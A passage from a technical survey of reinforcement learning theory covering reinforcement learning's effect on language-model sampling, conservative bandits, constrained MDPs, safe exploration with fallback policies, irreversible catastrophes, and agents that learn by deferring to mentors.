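For example, suppose the original model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and the trained model always solves the first but never the second. Averaged over the two problems, the success rate for one attempt rises from 1% to 50%, but the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds falls from 92% to 50%. Training has made the model much more reliable but removed a correct answer that repeated sampling would probably have found.

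Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion the same year. They trained for much longer on more varied tasks and regularly reset the penalty's reference policy. Their model improved even on some tasks where the original had failed every attempt. This is good evidence that sharpening in the narrow sense doesn't fully explain the improvement, but it doesn't show that the answers were completely new, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

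Exploration bonuses seem to help preserve variety. In another 2025 study, Jens Tuyls, Dylan Foster and colleagues rewarded a model for answers whose internal representations differed from those of its other answers. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well with 80 attempts on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, as the same model with standard training did with 256. The bonus was computed from the pretrained model's own representations, so this exploration still depended on what the model had already learned.

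The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis show that by October 2026 models could find important proofs that no person had found, but they do not show how much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning. A pretrained model that produced such a proof once in a million attempts could also have found it with enough computing power and a reliable proof checker.

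## Learning under safety constraints, 2016 to 2026

A regret bound limits an agent's total loss but doesn't restrict when the losses occur. Optimistic agents tend to lose the most early, when they know least. A company that replaces a working system with a learning agent could run short of money before the agent improves, and a robot could damage itself before it learns to walk. Researchers in safe exploration set a limit that the agent must respect while it learns, and work out how much this increases regret.

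### Earning a budget for exploration

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to test new versions of its website without its total income ever falling more than 10% below what the current version would have earned. The current website is a default arm with a known average reward μ₀. After every round t, the average rewards of the arms pulled in rounds 1 to t must add up to at least (1 − α)μ₀t, where α is 0.1 in this example.

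The agent builds up a budget for exploration by pulling the default arm. If μ₀ is 0.5, the required total reward rises by 0.45 per round and the default arm yields 0.5, so each default pull adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried arm might yield no reward, which would use up 0.45, so the agent needs nine default pulls before it first tries one.

The simplest strategy, BudgetFirst, pulls the default arm until it has saved enough reward to cover the worst-case regret of UCB, then runs UCB. With four alternative arms and 10,000 rounds, that regret is about √(AE) = 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Saving 200 takes 4,000 default pulls, which add 2,000 to the regret if the best arm's mean reward is 1. For a million rounds, saving takes 40,000 pulls. The safety limit multiplies the regret bound by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 here.

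Wu and colleagues' own algorithm, Conservative UCB, explores as soon as it can afford to. In each round it finds the arm that UCB would pull and makes a pessimistic estimate of the budget that would remain afterwards. If the estimate is negative, it pulls the default arm instead. Up to logarithms, the regret is at most of order

√(AE) + A/(αμ₀).

The added term is 80 in the example and grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. It stays small because the agent soon stops pulling bad arms, which limits how much of the budget they use up. If the default arm is nearly as good as the best one, pulling it to rebuild the budget loses little reward. If the default arm is much worse, the agent soon finds arms with higher rewards than the default, and pulling those also builds up the budget.

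Wu and colleagues also proved that regret of order A/(αμ₀) is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the agent has to meet the limit only at the end of the run.

### Following a baseline policy

In an MDP, the default is a baseline policy, such as the one a company already uses. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extended the budget method to this setting. If the environment resets after each episode, the method works much as it does for bandits. The agent estimates a new policy's value pessimistically, by subtracting the exploration bonus instead of adding it, and follows the baseline when the budget is too small. The number of episodes in which their conservative version of UCBVI follows the baseline grows only like log E, so the regret still grows like √E.

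Without resets, following the baseline may not rebuild the budget immediately, because an experiment can leave the agent in a state where even the baseline earns little reward for a long time. The conservative version of UCRL2 may therefore have to follow the baseline for about √T steps. Its guarantee also requires that every policy eventually reach every state, which rules out traps.

Garcelon and colleagues tested this version on a simulated warehouse that holds up to six items. The baseline earned 0.565 per step, and the best policy earned 0.603. In 100 runs, the conservative agent never broke the limit, while ordinary UCRL2 often broke it in the first 15,000 steps.

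A budget that accumulates over episodes still allows very bad episodes. If α is 10%, the agent can follow the baseline for 90 episodes and then collect nothing for ten. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead requires the expected reward to stay above a threshold in every episode, so the agent cannot use earlier rewards to make up for later exploration. When the optimistic policy might fall below the threshold, the paper's algorithm, StepMix, chooses at random between that policy's action and the baseline's at each step.

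This adds about H³SAΔ/κ² to the regret, where Δ is the baseline's shortfall from the best policy and κ is how far the threshold lies below the baseline. In the small example with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, if the best policy earns 9, the baseline earns 6 and the threshold is 5.4, the added term is about 333,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The standard term √(H³SAE) overtakes it after about 2.8 million episodes. When the agent may use surplus reward from earlier episodes to offset shortfalls in later ones, the corresponding lower bound is only about 56,000.

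### Policy certificates

*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a learning agent that issues a certificate before each episode. The certificate gives a range for the policy's expected reward and a limit on how far the policy falls short of the best one. A doctor supervising such an agent would want this information before the next patient arrives.

An optimistic algorithm computes an upper estimate of the best possible value. With the same model and confidence ranges, it can also compute a lower estimate of its own policy's value. If these estimates are 9 and 6.5, the policy's expected reward lies between them and is at most 2.5 below the best. A hospital that requires an expected reward of at least 7 would have the doctor take over.

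With high probability, all the certificates are correct, and for Dann and colleagues' main algorithm their sum is of order √(H²SAE) + S²AH³ when transitions are the same at every step. This also bounds the total regret, because each certificate is at least as large as the regret in its episode. In the small example, the average certificate is about 0.46 after a million episodes and 0.01 after 100 million.

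Steier suggests collecting data until a policy's certificate is small enough, and only then deploying it. But if the doctor takes over every time the certificate is too large, the agent never tries its own choices on unusual patients, and its certificates for them may stay too large. A certificate also covers only the expected reward, so the result for a single patient can be much worse.

### Adding a limit on cost

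Safety is often separate from reward, as it is for a driver who wants to reach a destination without leaving the road, speeding or hitting other cars, an example from *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020). In a constrained MDP, each action has a cost between 0 and 1 as well as a reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value among those whose expected total cost per episode is within a fixed limit.

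Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or a slow route with a reward of 2 and no cost. Its expected cost must not exceed 2. The best permitted policy picks each route half the time, for an expected reward of 6 and an expected cost of 2. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that uses no randomness, but a constrained MDP may not.

This policy counts as safe even though half of its episodes have a cost of 4. The limit applies to the *expected* cost, so it suits costs that add up over time, such as wear or fuel, much better than accidents that are unacceptable even once.

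Regret now compares the agent with the best policy that meets the limit. A policy's constraint violation is its expected cost minus the limit. Both can be negative in a given episode, because an unsafe policy may earn more than the best safe one. Suppose the robot always takes the fast route in its first episode and always takes the slow route in its second:

| | Expected reward | Expected cost | Regret | Violation |
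|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1, fast route | 10 | 4 | −4 | 2 |
| Episode 2, slow route | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Sum with signs | | | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of positive values only | | | 4 | 2 |

The signed sums equal those of a perfect agent, although the robot broke the limit in one episode and earned too little in the other.

Some common algorithms behave like this. They choose the policy with the highest reward minus a weight times the cost, and raise the weight whenever the cost exceeds the limit. In the example, the fast route is better at any weight below 2 and the slow route at any weight above 2, so the weight moves up and down around 2 and the robot keeps switching routes. If it alternates for a million episodes, the signed violation is zero and the positive violation is one million. Researchers have observed such oscillations in practice, as Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Improved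 Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

Many recent papers count only positive violations, so later caution does not offset earlier breaches. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches can cause irreversible harm.

### Learning which policies are safe

Efroni and colleagues' OptCMDP algorithm extends the optimism of UCRL2 from reward to cost. The agent assumes a policy is safe until it has evidence otherwise, so it breaks the cost limit while learning. But each violation gives it information about costs, which restricts how often this can happen. Regret and positive violation are both at most of order √(H⁴S²AE).

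In the small example, the bound on total violation is two million after a million episodes, or an average excess cost of up to 2 per episode. Reducing the bound on the average to 0.2 takes 100 million episodes. The total violation grows sublinearly for the same reason as the regret, but it can keep growing as long as the agent learns.

For algorithms that enforce constraints through a weighted penalty, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed sums of regret and violation, in which negative terms offset positive ones. They left open whether stronger guarantees were possible. According to Zuo, Wang and He, later work achieved bounds of order √E on both regret and violation when only the positive terms are counted.

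### Never breaking the limit

An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot tell which policies are safe, so algorithms that never break the limit start with a known safe policy whose expected cost is below the limit. The difference between the limit and this cost is the policy's slack. Tao Liu and colleagues' OptPess-LP (2021) was the first of these algorithms with sublinear regret. Archana Bura and colleagues followed with DOPE in 2022, and Yu and colleagues with DOPE+.

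All three algorithms use optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. To estimate an action's cost, the agent takes the average cost so far and adds one allowance for error in that average and another for error in the transition probabilities. It then looks for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. If the allowances are large enough, every policy that passes this test is safe, except with a small probability δ over the whole run.

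The best policy usually uses up the entire limit, so it fails the test at first. Suppose the agent overestimates that policy's cost by u. A mixture of the best policy and the known safe one would pass if it used the safe policy with a probability of about u/slack. Since the safe policy may earn almost nothing, this can reduce the reward by up to uH/slack. With 10 steps and a slack of 1, each 0.1 of uncertainty about cost can reduce the reward by up to 1. The exploration bonus has to be larger to compensate, and the regret is larger by a similar factor.

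The table gives the bounds that Yu and colleagues list. The last two columns show how many episodes the small example needs before the guaranteed average regret falls to 1, with constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

| Algorithm | Regret | Positive violation | Slack of 5 | Slack of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | √(H⁴S²AE) | √(H⁴S²AE) | 4 million | 4 million |
| OptPess-LP | √(H⁶S³AE)/slack | 0 | 160 million | 4 billion |
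| DOPE | √(H⁶S²AE)/slack | 0 | 16 million | 400 million |
| DOPE+ | √(H⁵S²AE)/slack | 0 | 1.6 million | 40 million |

Without a safety limit, the standard bound gives 40,000 episodes. Part of the difference comes from loose proofs. DOPE+ improves on DOPE's regret bound by a factor of √H by using the same variance argument as UCBVI. With a slack of 5, its bound is even better than that of OptCMDP, which is allowed to break the limit.

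Requiring the agent to earn at least a baseline reward only adds a term to the regret, whereas limiting its cost multiplies the regret. This is probably because a near-optimal policy earns more than the baseline, so the reward requirement stops restricting the agent once it has learned enough. The cost limit continues to restrict the agent because the best policy's cost is right at the limit.

### The price of a safe final policy

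If only the final policy has to be safe, the agent may break the limit during training. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many episodes this takes. If the final policy may exceed the limit by up to ε, their algorithm finds one within ε of the best in about H³SA/ε² episodes, as many as without any safety limit. If the final policy must not exceed the limit at all, the algorithm needs about

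H⁵SA/(ε²ζ²)

episodes, where ζ is the slack of the safest possible policy. A strict limit therefore takes (H/ζ)² times as many episodes. The table shows the small example with ε = 0.1.

| Slack ζ | Small violation allowed | No violation allowed | Extra episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 million | 16 million | 12 million |
| 1 | 4 million | 400 million | 396 million |
| 0.1 | 4 million | 40 billion | about 40 billion |

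To make sure the final policy is safe, the agent plans for a slightly stricter limit. Lowering the limit by Δ can reduce the best achievable reward by up to ΔH/ζ. To keep this loss within ε/2, Δ can be at most εζ/(2H), which is 0.005 when ζ is 1. The agent must then estimate costs to within about 0.005, and the required number of episodes grows with the inverse square of this error.

Liu and colleagues show that this matches a known lower bound up to logarithms, so the factor of 1/ζ² is unavoidable. This suggests that much of the regret of DOPE+ is also unavoidable. An algorithm that never breaks the limit can return one of its training policies at random, and that policy also meets the limit. If the algorithm's average regret fell faster than √(H⁵SA/E)/ζ, it would find a safe policy in fewer episodes than the lower bound. When the known policy's slack is close to ζ, the regret bound for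 DOPE+ exceeds that rate by only a factor of √S. The argument assumes that knowing a safe policy in advance doesn't make the hardest problems easier.

An algorithm can break the safety limit during training and still return a safe final policy. The 2026 algorithm also returns a mixture of its training policies, and its guarantee uses the signed sum of violations. In the delivery example, an equal mixture of "always fast" and "always slow" is the best permitted policy, but the robot exceeded the limit by 2 when it tried the fast route. The mixture meets the limit only on average over the random choice of policy. If the robot draws "always fast" after deployment, that episode again has a cost of 4.

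### Violations that stop growing

Without a known safe policy, the agent has to accept some violations, but their total need not grow like √E. FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo, Wang and He, keeps the sum of positive violations nearly constant, up to logarithmic factors. In each episode it plans for a limit stricter than the real one, by a margin that shrinks as the agent learns. Safe episodes do not offset unsafe ones in this sum, so the margin has to cover the likely error in each episode and shrinks no faster than those errors do. The algorithm also penalises extreme changes in its policy and in the weight it gives the safety constraint, which reduces oscillation between safe and unsafe policies.

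In return, the regret grows like E^(5/6). With constants set to one, this is 100,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √E. Halving the average regret per episode takes 64 times as many episodes, rather than four times as many.

This slower rate may not be necessary. Zuo and colleagues cite a 2025 algorithm by Stradi and others that combines near-constant positive violation with √E regret, but it bounds only a signed sum of regret and guarantees convergence only for an average of its policies. FlexDOME bounds positive regret and guarantees that its latest policy approaches the best one.

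*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* by Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) presents algorithms that balance several rewards under a safety limit. If the agent knows a policy that meets the limit with some slack, it never has to break the limit, even if it must first estimate the slack. If it has to find such a policy itself, the total violation is at most a constant. In both cases, the gap between the final policy and the best one shrinks like 1/√E.

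### Limits on every step

A limit on the total cost of an episode allows one very dangerous action if the others are harmless. A step-wise constraint instead limits the average cost of each action. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) call an action safe if its average cost is within the limit and every state it might lead to still offers a safe action. One can find these actions by working backwards from the last step.

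The SVAE algorithm does not need a known safe policy. It keeps a list of actions that might be safe, removes those that the data show to be unsafe, and plans optimistically with the rest. Regret grows at most like √E, and the sum of all positive violations over all steps is at most of order H√(SAE) + S²AH². In the small example, this expression is about 103,000 after a million episodes, or 0.1 per episode. If every unsafe cost exceeds the limit by at least a fixed amount, the total violation grows only like a power of log E.

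Safety limits can also make the rewards easier to learn. Suppose an action leads at random to one of two states, and one of those states offers no safe action. The agent must then avoid the action that leads there, which removes a source of randomness. If the total reward has no randomness under any safe policy, the regret grows only like a power of log E.

Rare dangers remain difficult to detect safely. If an action leads to a state without safe options once in 1,000 tries, the agent needs about 1,000 tries to discover this, and it does so by entering that state. Zuo and colleagues prove that regret must depend on how hard it is to identify such actions, as well as on the randomness of the rewards.

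### Experiments with a fallback policy

The bounds so far are for small numbers of states, whereas real robots have continuous positions and speeds. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method for such systems. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on past data, and uses that policy as a fallback.

Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback policy. Suppose the limit is 2 and the cost so far is 1.2. If the prediction is 0.7, the total is 1.9 and the agent takes the action. If the prediction is 0.9, the total is 2.1 and the fallback policy takes over.

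The agent trains in a learned model of its environment, where each simulated run ends as soon as the fallback would take over. The agent then receives, as a reward, a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from there, so it learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely earn more. A bonus for uncertain situations encourages it to gather data that will make later predictions less pessimistic.

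Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The regret is at most √E times a power of a quantity that measures how much there is to learn about the environment. This bound is sublinear only if that quantity grows slowly enough. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, well-calibrated uncertainty estimates and a safe fallback policy.

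In simulation, fallback policies were trained under slightly wrong physics, and the agent then continued learning under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other algorithm that stayed within the limit. It also stayed within the limit on a task where the agent saw only small greyscale images.

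SOOPER was then used to train a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. In five training runs on the real car, it stayed within the cost limit and ended with about twice the reward of the fallback policy. This is encouraging, but five runs are too few to establish a low failure rate. If 40% of training runs broke the limit, all five would still stay within it about 8% of the time. The practical version of SOOPER also estimates its uncertainty from disagreement among neural networks, a method the proof does not cover.

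Wendl and colleagues list two problems for future work: guarantees for particular dangerous states instead of expected total cost, and learning in a single run without resets.

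## Irreversible mistakes and asking for help, 2017 to 2026

The safety limits described so far mostly restrict expected cost, and an episode that goes badly still ends in a reset. But a surgical robot can't undo a fatal cut, and a car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) call any irreparable harm a catastrophe, whatever its scale. A small average loss doesn't rule out a catastrophe, so what matters is whether one ever happens.

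### What a vanishing average permits

Suppose an agent causes a catastrophe in episode e with probability 1/√e. Its average risk over E episodes falls at the standard rate of 1/√E. The expected number of catastrophes is 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√E, the same sum as in the proof for UCBVI. That is about 200 catastrophes after 10,000 episodes and about 2,000 after a million.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell consider an agent that faces a constant 1/√T risk of catastrophe in each of T steps. If a catastrophe ends the run, the agent's chance of surviving all T steps tends to zero as T grows, even though the risk per step falls. For 100 steps, the risk per step is 10%, and the agent survives about once in 38,000 runs. For 10,000 steps, the risk per step is 1%, and the chance of survival is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

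Logarithmic regret is not enough either. If the risk of a catastrophe in episode e is 1/(e + 1), the expected number in 10,000 episodes is only about 9, but the chance of having none is 1 in 10,001, and it falls toward zero as the episodes continue. An agent has a nonzero chance of never causing a catastrophe only if its risks add up to a finite total. With a risk of 1/(e + 1)², for example, that chance is 50%.

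### Why a larger penalty does not help

A designer might try to prevent catastrophes by giving them a very large negative reward. In the small example, the standard regret bound of 200,000 after a million episodes allows 20,000 catastrophes that each lose an episode's full reward of 10.

Now suppose the designer makes a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad, so that it loses 10,000. The bound assumes rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it applies only after the designer divides all rewards by 1,000. In the original units, the bound becomes 200 million, which is still equivalent to 20,000 catastrophes at a loss of 10,000 each.

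A larger penalty can even make an optimistic agent explore more. The simple bonus is proportional to the range of possible rewards, so it grows with the penalty. The differences between ordinary actions then become tiny relative to the bonus, and the agent needs far more tries to tell the actions apart.

### How many disasters an agent needs to learn from

These calculations show the most regret the bound allows, and an agent can do much better. The √E rate comes from problems with very small gaps, but a plainly disastrous action has a large gap. If one arm of a bandit always causes a disaster and the other never does, UCB1 pulls the disastrous arm about 17 times in 10,000 rounds, however large the penalty.

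An action that is rarely disastrous takes longer to reject. If it causes a disaster once in 1,000 tries and has no compensating benefit, its gap is a thousandth of the penalty. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the simple bonus falls below this gap after about a million tries, which cause about 1,000 disasters. A bonus based on variance falls below it after about 1,000 tries, or about one disaster.

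The number of disasters needed rises again if the risky action has benefits. If the benefits offset 90% of the expected harm, the gap is ten times smaller, and even the agent with the variance bonus needs about 100 disasters to reject the action. The long series of catastrophes that a √E bound allows is therefore most plausible when the risk is almost worth taking under the reward function. When the risk is clearly not worth taking, a well-designed agent needs only a few disasters to reject each dangerous action.

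When harm is irreversible, though, even a few mistakes are too many. An agent with no prior knowledge has to try every action at least once, because any of them might be the best. The small example has 400 combinations of step, state and action. If each has a 1% chance of being fatal, the agent has about a 2% chance of surviving one try of each. If it could reset after each fatal mistake, it would lose about four episodes.

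### Two environments that an agent cannot tell apart

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple proof that sublinear regret is impossible if traps may exist. The agent has two actions, a and b. In one environment, it receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes a, but if it ever takes b, it enters a trap and receives 0 forever. In a second environment, a and b are swapped.

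Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. Suppose it chooses a with probability q. In the first environment it enters the trap with probability 1 − q, and in the second with probability q. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so the agent's expected regret over T steps is at least T/2 in one of the two environments.

In the coin-toss problem for bandits, each pull gives a little information and risks only a little reward, but in an environment with a trap, the only informative action may also be the one that loses all future reward.

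In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Avoiding everything unfamiliar does not solve the problem, because the agent may miss Heaven.

Even an agent with plenty of data can face a similar problem if its model predicts only the average outcome of an action. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves this with two environments that have the same average predictions. Suppose an agent has 100 units of time and can reach its goal by a crossing that takes 20 or a detour that takes 24. In one environment the crossing is safe. In the other, the agent has a 10% chance of getting stuck there for good, which raises the expected time for the crossing to 0.9 × 20 +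 0.1 × 100 = 28, so it should take the detour. A planner that uses only average predictions chooses the same route in both environments, and loses 4 units in at least one of them.

### How regret bounds avoid traps

Kosoy's argument does not apply to the results in earlier sections because they assume that mistakes are recoverable, either through resets or a finite diameter. *Dimensional regret without resets*, a 2018 post, derives a bound for one long run, but assumes that no action can reduce the long-term value the agent can still achieve.

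Other work, such as the γ-regret bound for FOCUS, measures regret from the agent's current state, so an agent already in Kosoy's trap has no further regret. Kosoy notes that algorithms meant for a general enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter if they have sublinear regret in this sense.

These assumptions are reasonable for a program that plays a video game, since the game restarts, but they leave out the most serious risk for a spacecraft or a surgical robot, which is a mistake that can't be undone.

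### Why a guarantee for every environment requires trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that meeting even a very weak guarantee can lead an agent to disaster. They study agents that might face any environment a computer program can describe, including ones that never return to the same state. The guarantee, called strong asymptotic optimality, requires that in every such environment the agent's expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. This is much weaker than sublinear regret against the best policy from the start, because an agent can satisfy it even after falling into a trap.

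The proof begins by showing that such an agent must try everything:

1. Suppose the agent repeatedly has the chance to carry out some sequence of actions, but does so only a finite number of times, say five.
2. There is another environment that has behaved identically so far, but in which a sixth try leads to the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent cannot tell the two apart without trying again. If it never does, it remains far from optimal in the second environment, which breaks the guarantee.

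The agent therefore carries out every such sequence infinitely often. If one of them has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most about 1 in 23,000, and it goes to zero as the tries continue. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has recurring opportunities to destroy itself. They regard the second outcome as a severe loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world, where many ordinary objects are dangerous.

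The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. It also gives no time limit, so an agent could operate safely for a very long time before anything goes wrong. The result is best read as an argument against demanding optimality in every conceivable environment. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but he could never be sure without trying it, and the risk was unacceptable.

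An agent with prior beliefs can decide that an experiment is not worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can take a certain reward of 1/2 or press a button. The button may never work, or it may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the button never working, and it values each later step 10% less than the one before. Pressing the button once at the start is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent presses it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the button will never work rises to about 99%, and the agent stops trying. If the button starts working at step 200, the agent never finds out. The agent does not have to try everything, but it gives up asymptotic optimality.

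Whether such an agent avoids traps depends on its prior. A good prior contains some of what people already know about the environment, and researchers have looked for ways to give the agent that knowledge without writing it all down.

### Delegating to a mentor

An agent that can ask someone what to do can learn about danger without experiencing it. Kosoy's 2019 paper proves a regret bound for this approach, which she calls delegative reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent can act or let a mentor act. If the mentor acts, the agent sees the chosen action and its result. The environment may contain traps and never resets.

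The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have at least a small probability ε of taking the best long-term action. It can therefore be far from optimal. If all actions are safe, a mentor that chooses at random is good enough.

The algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's behaviour. Before taking an action that its sampled hypothesis recommends, the agent checks every hypothesis it still considers possible. If the mentor might take that action under every one, the action must be safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent lets the mentor decide, and uses the mentor's action to help rule out hypotheses.

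Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, so the agent effectively plans over 1/(1 − γ) steps. Its regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and it delegates about (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times. The table shows both with constants set to one.

| Effective number of steps | Regret | Average regret per step | Delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 0.01 | 100 |

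Halving the average regret takes 16 times as many steps, versus four times under the square-root rate. The regret here counts a trap as a permanent loss, so a low bound also limits the chance of entering one. In the first row, a trap at the start would lose up to 10,000, so its probability can be at most about 10%. The algorithm takes small risks because it drops hypotheses that have become improbable, and one of those may be true.

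The bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, it is uninformative until the effective number of steps exceeds a trillion. The result mainly shows that occasional advice makes sublinear regret possible in environments with traps, where trial and error alone cannot achieve it.

### Making the total risk vanish

Plaut, Zhu and Russell focus on avoiding catastrophe and ignore other rewards. In their model, the payoff in each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through the whole run. Regret is the mentor's probability of getting through minus the agent's. They require both this *total* regret and the share of steps in which the agent asks for help to go to zero as the planned run gets longer. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one can see whether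 a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

To learn from a mentor's answer, the agent must be able to use it in other situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell make an assumption they call local generalisation: copying the mentor's action from one situation to a similar one is worse than the mentor's own choice there by at most L times the distance between the two situations. With L = 1 and a distance of 0.001, copying the earlier answer adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

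This alone is not enough. They prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks in a vanishing share of steps has a worst-case regret that tends to 1, the largest possible value. In the worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would almost certainly have avoided. This holds even if each situation is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where the mentor's action in one section gives no information about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

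The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of sufficiently simple rules, such as "brake if the distance is below some threshold". The usual measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. Threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1. If the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated on a few points, there is an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking both go to zero. Roughly, the conditions that make ordinary online learning possible also make it possible to avoid catastrophe with help.

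### How the agent decides when to ask

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues gave a more general version of this result. In each step their agent does the following:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do, using a standard learning algorithm trained on the answers so far.
2. It checks whether the mentor has already taken that action in a situation within a distance r of the current one.
3. If so, it takes the action, and occasionally asks the mentor anyway to improve its predictions.
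4. If not, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor says.

The check in the second step makes wrong predictions much less dangerous. Suppose a single number describes each situation, L is 1, and the run lasts 100 million steps. Up to constants and logarithms, the agent asks for help about a million times and sets r to 0.0001, and the learning algorithm makes about 100 wrong predictions. Each wrong prediction adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, because the mentor has taken the same action in a very similar situation, so the total added risk is at most about 0.01.

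When n numbers describe each situation, the added risk and the share of steps in which the agent asks for help both fall like T^(−1/(2n+2)). For n = 1 this is T^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many steps. For n = 10, halving them takes about four million times as many steps, and after 100 million steps the formula still gives 43% for both. Nearly every situation remains unfamiliar because similar ones are hard to find in many dimensions.

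### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can easily avoid catastrophe if it does nothing useful, so Plaut and colleagues turned their result into a regret bound for MDPs with ordinary rewards, traps, infinitely many states and no resets. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and run separately for T steps. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's, so if the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the regret is about T.

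The proof splits regret into two parts. One part comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would have taken in the same states. The other comes from having reached worse states than the mentor did. Local generalisation now applies to transition probabilities. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar state, the probabilities of the next states are close to those under the mentor's own choice. The total chance that the agent's path departs from the mentor's in a harmful way is then no larger than the added risk in the catastrophe problem. A harmful departure can lose at most T, so the regret is at most about

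T × T^(−1/(2n+2)) = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

For n = 1 this is T^(3/4), or a million over 100 million steps. According to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first sublinear regret bound for infinite MDPs with irreversible mistakes. A 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent for infinite MDPs in which every mistake is recoverable. Traps therefore don't have to slow the rate of learning if the agent can ask for help, although the two results measure regret against different policies.

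Kosoy's bound compares the agent with the best possible policy, and this one with the mentor, so an agent with a mediocre mentor can satisfy it by doing only as well as the mentor. But this bound doesn't require the mentor to ever take the best action or the agent to ever observe a reward.

### A pessimistic agent with several mentors

Cohen, Catt and Hutter had already proposed Mentee, a mentored agent for general environments. It hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from it. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. In a simple simulation with traps, it outperformed both its weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

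*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) adds a rate of learning and a separate safety guarantee. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long period of good rewards, trying anything new risks a large loss for little gain.

Suppose L is 999 and the agent expects a reward of 1 per step if all goes well. If it thinks an unfamiliar situation has a 0.2% chance of leading to a reward of −999 per step forever, its expected reward per step drops to 0.998 − 1.998 = −1. A mentor takes over whenever its expected reward is −1 or lower. Mentors also take over at random so the agent can learn from what they do. This happens at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor then keeps control for a number of steps that grows slowly with t. With a discount factor of 0.9, these random periods take up about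 19% of steps around the millionth step and 3% around the billionth.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's expected future reward is close to or above that of its best mentor in all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. For a million steps, that is 10,000 exceptions, ignoring constants and a small increase in the exponent. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so it would not count an earlier fall into a trap.

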